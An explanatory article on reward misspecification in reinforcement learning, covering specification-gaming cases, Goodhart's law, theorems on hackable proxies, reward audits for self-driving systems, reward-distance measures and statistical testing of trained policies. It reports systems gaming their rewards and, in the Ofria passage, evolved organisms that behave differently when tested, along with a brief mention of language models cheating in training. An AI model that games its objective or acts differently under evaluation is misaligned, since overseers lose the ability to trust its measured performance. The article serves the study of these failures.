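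According to OpenAI, the loop earned more points than a boat can get by completing the course normally. Circling therefore met the coded objective better than racing did, and more training would not have sent the boat back to the race. Like the ball-touching robot, the program could collect a small reward repeatedly. The score presumably worked well enough for human players because they wanted to finish the race anyway.

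### A flipped brick and a crashed opponent

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. A reward for stacking alone came too rarely, so the researchers added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping the brick. The code detected a grasp by checking the brick's height, since the brick could be well above the table only if the arm was holding it.

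While researchers were designing rewards for a robot arm that was meant to lift a brick, the arm learned to flip the brick over instead. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, so the arm could earn it by turning the brick upside down without lifting it. A fuller description of success would also require the brick's top to be above its bottom, which nobody would think to tell a person.

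Other versions of the reward failed differently. With one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. With another, the arm never stacked the brick because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

The third example comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about programs that improve by simulated evolution. Simulated evolution copies the highest-scoring programs with random changes, so the score serves the same purpose as a reward. In 1997, a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could play on squares extremely far away. Versions that did this straight away won many games because the opposing programs expanded their stored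 boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

The tournament scored programs on winning itself, rather than on a stand-in for it. Its rules counted a crash as a loss and allowed distant moves on the infinite board. The students wanted a program that was good at noughts and crosses, but a program could also win by making its opponent run out of memory.

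### Three ways to reward the wrong thing

CoastRunners' score is only a proxy for the goal. When boats follow the course, those that get further usually hit more targets, so the score is a fair measure of their progress. This correlation depends on how people normally play, and it fails for a boat that stays in a lagoon.

Sometimes the objective leaves out something people value. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an evolutionary program that designed a system of lenses. The design met every formal requirement and outperformed earlier ones by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which the experts had never thought to rule out.

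A bug in the simulator or the scoring code can also produce high scores for bad behaviour. In 1997, a researcher named Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. Feldt expected slow progress, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that its value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

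The categories overlap, since measuring the brick's height from the wrong point was a bug that also made height a bad proxy. But they need different fixes. A programmer can fix an overflow without asking what anyone wants, but can't limit a lens's thickness until someone notices that it matters to them.

### Goodhart's law

Proxies often work for a while before they fail. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses exams as an example. Students who know more usually get higher marks, but if the incentives are strong enough, some will find ways to raise their marks without learning more.

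*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an example of how coded rules can diverge from the goal even without cheating. The designer of a content recommendation website cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the site's value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the engineers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

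Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises in every row of the table, while the goal rises until the third row and then falls. This happens because each gain in revenue reduces diversity by more than the last. At the start, raising revenue by 0.01 reduces diversity by about 0.0014. When all four numbers are 5, the same gain reduces it by 0.01, and in the fifth row by about 0.07. The system keeps trading diversity for revenue because its reward doesn't count the lost diversity. An engineer who checked only the first three rows would conclude that the proxy was excellent.

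Karwowski and colleagues explain the turning point geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. If the directions of the proxy and the goal are less than 90 degrees apart, the first steps that raise the proxy will almost always raise the goal too. But once the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the goal.

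In tests on many small artificial environments with randomly generated goals and proxies, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of experiments as optimisation of the proxy continued. Engineers don't choose rewards at random, so the figure is a poor guide to how often real proxies fail, but it shows that a fall is common, though not inevitable.

The kind of error in the proxy also matters. Suppose one goal detector in a football simulator sometimes miscounts by a single goal, and another is nearly always right but records 1,000 goals once in every 100,000 matches. If an engineer picks the highest-scoring of a million matches, they will get a match with many goals if they use the first detector, but almost certainly a recording error if they use the second. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three outcomes. If extreme values of the intended goal are more common than extreme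 errors, further optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation first stops helping and then does harm.

### When can a proxy be gamed?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe however far training goes. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

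J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the return under one function while lowering it under the other, and unhackable otherwise.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, it is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms.

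A small change in a room's value can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

Even the safe proxies fail if the robot can act at random. With the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, averages 0.6 on both the proxy and the goal. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half of days averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the goal, so the worse robot scores higher on the proxy.

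The main theorem applies when there are finitely many situations and actions, rewards are Markov, and the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with all those whose probabilities differ from it only slightly. Under these assumptions, two reward functions can be unhackable on the set of policies only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A safe proxy must therefore rank policies exactly as the goal does, or else provide no information about which policies are better.

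The set of all policies meets the condition, and so does the set of policies that come within any fixed margin of the best proxy score. Considering only good policies therefore doesn't help. But for any goal, a finite set of policies allows an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the goal and still ranks some policies above others. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this result by adding the requirement that the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each situation) not all lie on one line. The result for finite sets offers little practical reassurance, because neural networks usually output probabilities, which training adjusts by small amounts.

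Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It covers every pair of policies, including ones that training would never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, but the dishwashing reward counts as hackable if a possible policy would do so and leave the dishes dirty. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that any particular system will go wrong.

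Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan call this standard too restrictive in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from ordinary behaviour, such as how people normally drive, and define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the goal under that behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the goal than ordinary behaviour does. This definition is closer to what people mean when they say the boat cheated.

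### What happens to values left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved general results about incomplete objectives. They make four assumptions:

- The world has several attributes, and people's utility rises continuously with each of them.
- All the attributes draw on limited resources, so at the limit, one can increase only if another decreases.
- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- The machine's objective rises continuously with some of the attributes and ignores at least one, and the machine pushes this objective as high as it can go.

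If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the rule leaves out ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the rule includes, so the state would not be final. This is why diversity and well-being are zero in the last row of the table.

A minimum may be tolerable, so the second theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be as large as you like. For any given level of utility, the set of possible states above it must be closed and bounded. Loosely, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level. Then optimisation will eventually push utility down to any level, however low, or below it, if the minimum of an ignored attribute is low enough. If the set is not closed and bounded, this guarantee fails. In the website example,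 nothing can fall below zero, so the loss stops when the goal reaches 14.1.

These theorems give exact conditions under which Russell's warning holds that a system will often set ignored variables to extreme values. The most questionable condition is the shared limit on resources, because a machine gains nothing by lowering an ignored attribute unless doing so frees resources it can use.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the loss. The machine can keep the ignored attributes unchanged, but this is difficult if nobody has listed them. Or people can update the objective regularly, if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which even an objective that includes everything people care about can still have a catastrophic optimum.

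### Larger networks and sudden failures

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens to a flawed reward as the system trained on it becomes more capable. They used simulators of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and a diabetic patient's blood glucose, along with the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine proxies and a true reward for comparison, then trained networks whose sizes differed by factors of 100 to 10,000:

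| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Weight on health too small | No | No |
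| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest case is a motorway with a slip road. A neural network controls a few self-driving cars among many human drivers, and its reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the traffic already on the motorway. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway could drive faster, but the passengers on the slip road were stuck and the average commute became much longer. Tests of only the smaller networks would have given no warning of this.

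Capabilities other than model size also affected the true reward. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In *Riverraid*, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training eventually lowered the true reward, although using larger networks had not.

Two of the five failures are easier to dispute than the traffic result because they depend on how the true goal was chosen. In the COVID simulator, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political damage of restricting people before they see signs of an outbreak. In the glucose task, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, so they failed only if the patient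 wants the cheapest treatment.

Most of the proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even for policies that gamed them. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise.

Laidlaw and colleagues later used three of the same environments to test a remedy. They trained policies on the proxy but penalised them for spending time in situations that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches. For example, human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road. The table gives the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better (traffic and glucose are in thousands):

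| Policy | Traffic | COVID | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in every case and beat ordinary behaviour, though only narrowly for COVID. Penalising unusual actions instead of unusual situations didn't improve on ordinary behaviour for COVID or glucose. A policy can give only slightly less insulin than usual at each step and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table reports the best of several penalty strengths, chosen using the true reward, which an engineer with only a proxy would not have.

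In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tried to repair the proxy reward. They found that correcting it for only a few kinds of step may be enough to recover good behaviour, although their experiments used simulated preferences rather than real people's. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating during language-model training began as the true reward levelled off or dropped.

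### Are these just bugs?

These failures are often ordinary bugs. An engineer who sees the boat going in circles can change the reward and train again. The researchers who worked with the Lego bricks went on to train policies that stacked them in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. In 1994, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would learn to walk, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

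These repairs were easy because somebody watched the behaviour, it looked absurd, and another run took little effort. Judged by the scores alone, the runs might have looked successful. In a later experiment with jumping creatures, the researcher Krcah first rewarded the height of the centre of gravity, which sometimes produced tall towers that didn't move. Krcah then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some scores improved nearly tenfold, but watching the creatures showed that they were long poles that somersaulted and swung their feet into the air.

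Fixing one fault in a rule can also expose another. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, but they gave up on the collaboration after the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption, which doesn't have to involve a simulator. The designer of a real traffic system might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security flaws. Such assumptions can go unnoticed through a lot of testing. An evolved program playing the Atari game *Q\*bert* found a bug and used it to raise the record for such programs from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The game's original developers hadn't known about the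 bug, even though people had played the game for decades.

Faults are most likely to stay hidden if the tests use a weaker system, or if nobody can measure the true goal often enough to notice a decline. Pan and colleagues tried to catch bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one task, and guessing would score 50%.

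Tests can also miss a fault because the system behaves differently when tested. Ofria, who studies digital evolution, wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Each time a mutation occurred, the program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

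Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, but replication rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up replication only at random. An organism that performed them half the time, for example, had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

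## How can the rules be checked before training?

Engineers can catch many faults in a reward function before training by reading it, adding up its rewards for a few imagined episodes, or comparing it with another reward function. In practice, they mostly rely on trial and error, in which they train a policy, watch what it does and adjust the rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

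### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward. The participants came from four US research universities, and most were PhD students with experience of reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its task is to be hungry for as few of 200 steps as possible.

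The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct reward gave 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added other rewards, usually to encourage drinking. In the hardest layout, with food and water furthest apart, 53% of the submitted rewards failed to encode the task. The researchers calculated the best policy for each reward directly, so poor training can't explain these failures.

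One participant chose these numbers:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy is to stand by the water and drink for ever, even though the ranking looks sensible. The agent earns 0.3 on most steps there. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty, and it loses 1 for every hungry, thirsty step on the way back.

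Most participants (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The study used one artificial task with a one-hour limit, so the 53% may not apply to professional projects. But professional projects have far more than four numbers to get wrong.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 published papers on self-driving cars. They studied ten closely and wrote to the authors for missing details. They also proposed eight checks that an engineer can apply to any reward:

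| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Extra rewards for how to act, without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping, and none of the 8 of these studied closely discussed a guarantee |
| Order of preference | The reward ranks two episodes the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
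| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people do | All 9 accepted more risk than a drunk teenager poses |
| Loopholes | A trained policy does something bad that the reward encourages | A racing car stayed in the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people value | Example: passenger comfort |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms count the same thing | Example: collision penalty and repair costs |
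| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to suit one algorithm | All 8 groups that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the discount factor, step length or end conditions | 9 of 10 |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the others is only a warning. The check for loopholes usually requires a trained policy, but an engineer can do most of the other checks by hand.

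The engineer checks the order of preference by picking two episodes that everyone would rank the same way and adding up the rewards for each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted only 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a 1 km trip, the car that crashes earns about 501 points and the parked car earns 0.

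These were research systems in simulators, not commercial cars, and one of the nine was a racing game. The researchers had to assume the speed or length of some trips, but no plausible speed would reverse a result of 501 to 0.

### How much risk does a reward accept?

A reward can rank a completed trip above staying parked and staying parked above a crash, and still accept far too much risk. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which a completed trip earns 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. If q is the chance of a crash, the expected reward for driving is

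10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q

The expected reward for a trip is above zero whenever q, the chance of a crash, is below one in six. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected reward of 4, so training would favour it over staying parked.

Suppose each trip is 10 km. At a risk of one in six, the car completes five trips for every crash and drives about 55 km per collision. Knox and colleagues' rough estimates imply about 2,000 km per collision for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, and about 75,000 km for sober ones. The law bans the drunk teenagers from driving and allows the sober ones, so the risk that society accepts probably lies between the two. The example reward would need a crash penalty of about 2,000 points, instead of 50, to rule out more risk than the drunk teenagers pose, and about 75,000 to rule out more than the sober ones pose.

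Only two of the nine published rewards ranked staying parked above crashing. Under the stricter one, driving still scores higher than staying parked if collisions happen less often than about once per kilometre. The other, for crossing a junction, gives about 0.8 for crossing safely, −10.1 for crashing and −1 for waiting until time runs out. Crossing therefore scores higher on average than waiting whenever the risk of a crash is below 16.5%, almost the same as the one in six in the lecture example.

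A very large penalty can stop a car from learning to drive, just as a large injury penalty can teach a football team to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty from a small value to its true value during training. Engineers must also check that the learning algorithm receives the full penalty. Some training programs clip every reward to between −1 and 1, which would make a million-point crash penalty no larger than the reward for arriving.

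Expressing every outcome in money would at least give the terms a common unit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-100-million risk of death would cost about 12 cents. Knox and colleagues didn't know of anyone who had trained a self-driving car this way.

### What can an engineer learn from the code?

Double counting is often visible in the code. If a collision penalty includes damage to the car and another term subtracts repair costs, the reward counts the same damage twice. The engineer can remove the damage from one term, but should check the total first because another term may already correct for the double counting, as OpenAI Five's odd-looking penalty for killing an enemy did.

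A wrong sign is easy to miss in a formula, but adding up the rewards for a successful trip exposes it. Suppose a car's reward for progress is the distance left now minus the distance left one step ago. This number is negative whenever the car gets closer, so a successful trip has a negative total and training would teach the car to drive away. Adding up the rewards around a closed loop shows whether a policy could gain reward by repeating the loop, as the circling bicycle did.

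These sums are easier when the return has a plain meaning. If the reward is −1 for each step until the goal, the return is minus the time taken. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the chance of winning. The return is harder to interpret when every step towards the goal earns a reward, as with the bicycle.

Even a correctly calculated reward can be based on a poorly chosen outcome. If a car earns reward in proportion to the distance it covers, one that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second service for their own commutes.

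The discount factor may be in another file, but it changes what the reward means. One of the audited systems used a discount factor of 0.9 with ten steps a second, so a penalty 2.2 seconds away kept only 10% of its value. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 37 metres in that time.

The code also can't show how a policy will behave in every environment. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, searched for situations that would expose faults in a driving reward. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, which a standard measure of difficulty would have rated as easy. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks. The review calls it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a task as complex as driving.

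How well a reward works also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues trained agents on the food-and-water task with 5,196 different rewards, then retrained them with a different discount factor or step size. The new rankings of the rewards barely correlated with the old ones (0.04 to 0.12). One reward did well with a discount factor of 0.8 and badly with 0.99. An engineer who tunes a reward by trial and error may therefore be fitting it to one algorithm and its settings. Among the participants, 22 had tried more than one reward and had rewards that were valid in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them submitted a reward that, with at least one standard algorithm, did much worse than another reward they had tried.

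Screening before training can also miss large differences in how easy rewards are to learn from. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button, and all eight passed the initial check. After a million steps of training, the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

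Researchers have also found ways to compare reward functions without training a policy. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies. If all the rewards are tiny, a function and its negative have nearly the same numbers but rank policies in opposite order.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC that ignores harmless differences. It first replaces the reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and reaching s′, with

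C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states, A is a random action and E means the average. This removes any potential-based bonus. For example, raising the potential of s by 1 lowers the first term by 1 and raises the average of −R(s, A, S′) by 1, so the changes cancel.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves, which removes differences in scale. The distance is

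D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

EPIC gives equivalent rewards a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and opposite ones 1. It can also distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a grid with a cliff and found a distance of 0.27 between them. Both rewards had the same best route when moves always worked as intended. When the robot could slip, only one reward made a detour away from the edge the best route.

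The distance also limits regret, which is the return lost, as measured by one reward, by following the best policy for the other. Gleave and colleagues proved that regret is at most a constant times the distance, provided the sample covers the moves that both policies make. But with 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and all moves sampled equally, the constant can reach 64 million times the typical size of the reward. The guarantee is therefore of little use unless the distance is extremely small.

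In experiments, EPIC was more useful than the bound suggests, but it depended on the sample. The researchers measured how far several rewards were from the true reward in a maze, using moves from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained a policy on each reward and scored it on the true one, where numbers closer to zero are better:

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
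|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The researchers designed Mirage to make the measure fail. It matches the true reward except near a false goal behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. Neither the random policy nor the expert went there often enough to reveal the difference. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret, because training takes the policy into situations that were rare in the data. Checking every possible move would solve this problem, but *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*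 (2025) notes that doing so is feasible only in small environments.

### STARC and the need for a trusted reference

The theorem on hackable proxies shows when two rewards can conflict, but not how much damage the conflict can do. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) measures that damage using distances between rewards, which are zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment.

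STARC ignores one more difference than EPIC, which is how a reward varies across an action's possible results when its average stays the same. Suppose a kick is equally likely to reach either of two teammates. A reward of 1 for reaching either has the same average as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other, so choosing between these rewards doesn't affect the ranking of policies. EPIC treats them as different because the odds might change in another environment.

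A STARC distance d also gives a stronger guarantee. If the second reward rates one policy at least as highly as another, switching to that policy can lower the first reward's return by at most

U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × d

where U is a constant. There is also a lower bound, so a large distance means that some switch of this kind really does cause a large loss. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a standard version of STARC had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, against 0.78 for EPIC.

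The estimates are less reliable in continuous environments. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, although the true distance was 0. They estimated 1.71 for an opposite reward, and their estimates put all the rewards tested in the right order. An engineer could use these estimates to rank candidate rewards, but not to declare one safe.

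All these measures give only the distance between two reward functions, so one of the two must be a trusted reference. An engineer who already had a reward that captured the goal would often not need another. A reference is still useful when it is too slow or expensive to use throughout training, or when the engineer wants to check whether an edit has changed the reward more than intended. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agree, but rewards can agree because they all leave out the same thing.

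Even benchmark rewards can be poor standards for checking new rules. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine policies for a simulated humanoid earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts earned similar scores by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares the preferences implied by the reward directly with a person's, so no reference reward is needed. According to the paper, the result may mislead if the person's stated preferences aren't their real ones.

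### From objectives to fitted weights

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) proposes a way to build a reward without trial and error. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters until they reach a fundamental objective. For a car, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", and "drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". The designer then chooses a measure for each, such as trip time in seconds or a passenger's satisfaction score.

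This step still depends on judgement. For collisions, the paper suggests measuring peak acceleration or jerk (how suddenly acceleration changes). But an emergency stop that prevents a collision also produces high acceleration, and hitting a cyclist at low speed may produce very little.

The second step removes redundant measurements using a diagram of what causes what. The reward can leave out an outcome if it includes all of that outcome's direct causes. For example, if hard braking and sharp cornering fully explain discomfort, and measuring them with sensors costs less than surveying satisfaction, the reward can use the sensors. A standard algorithm finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers every outcome. This step fits poorly with Knox's earlier advice to reward outcomes rather than ways of achieving them, since the reward would now penalise braking itself.

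The third step sets the weights by asking a person to choose between imaginary trips. Suppose the reward depends only on time and cost. If the person would pay $5 to save ten minutes, a minute is worth at least 50 cents to them. If they wouldn't pay $10, it is worth less than a dollar. Each answer rules out some of the remaining weights, and the method picks questions that rule out as many as possible. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms in the reward, and setting the weights more precisely takes relatively few extra questions.

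Every question is about something the earlier answers left open, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means that a mistaken answer never produces a contradiction. If the person misreads one question, the method may discard the correct weights and never return to them.

The method also assumes that the designer knows the causes and that a weighted sum can express the goal, which rules out goals such as a strict limit on fouls. Shi and Knox support the method with proofs about the selection algorithm and known limits on the number of questions. They report no experiment, so it is unknown whether people can answer the questions reliably or whether the resulting rewards are better than those engineers write by trial and error.

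## How can anyone verify what the trained system will do?

Even after checking a reward function, an engineer still has to determine whether the code computes the intended formula, whether the trained policy meets its specification, and whether the specification captures what people want. A football-playing system can fail on any one of these alone. A swapped sign could reward losing, a policy trained with a correct reward could never learn to score, and a policy could win every match as specified but injure its opponents.

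Engineers can mostly check the code by hand, and people have to judge whether the specification captures what they want. The trained policy is harder to check than the code because nobody wrote it, and it may have a huge number of parameters (OpenAI Five's has about 159 million). To check the policy against a specification such as "never tackles from behind", an engineer can run it many times and count the failures, or try to prove that no failure is possible.

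### What a clean record shows

Suppose a simulated team plays n matches without a single tackle from behind. If the chance of such a tackle in any one match is p, and the matches are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

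p ≈ 3/n

If the system plays 1,000 matches without a failure, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, a run of 1,000 matches with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

Ruling out rare failures takes a lot of testing. Knox and colleagues use a figure of one collision per 75,000 km for sober teenage drivers. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does better, engineers would need it to drive about 225,000 km without a collision. If the car crashes and they retrain it, they should start counting again, because retraining produces a new policy.

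The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use, that somebody notices every failure, and that nobody chooses situations to make the system fail. Suppose a Go program misplays a kind of position that comes up once in a billion ordinary games. A million test games will almost certainly miss it. But an opponent who knows how to set up that position can do so in nearly every game, which raises the failure rate from one in a billion to almost 100%.

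### OpenAI Five's 42 losses

After OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether unusual play could beat it consistently. From 18 to 21 April 2019, they let the public play against it online. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42. But people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, so its failure rate depends on what counts as a game:

| What the engineer counts | Failures | Total | Rate |
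|---|---|---|---|
| All games, with abandoned ones as wins | 42 | 7,257 | 0.58% |
| Games that nobody abandoned | 42 | 4,117 | 1.02% |
| Teams that won at least once | 29 | 3,193 | 0.91% |

The researchers used the first count and reported that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its games. They noted that people often quit when losing, so leaving out abandoned games probably understates the program's performance. But some people quit right after an unfavourable choice of heroes, before the main game began, and a few probably quit for technical or personal reasons. Counting every abandoned game as a win may therefore make the program look slightly too good.

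Counting or excluding the abandoned games affects the loss rate more than chance does. If the games were independent, there could easily have been 30 or 55 losses instead of 42, for a loss rate between about 0.4% and 0.76%. Excluding the abandoned games moves the rate outside that range. The games weren't fully independent, though, because the 42 losses were to only 29 teams, so at least one team won more than once.

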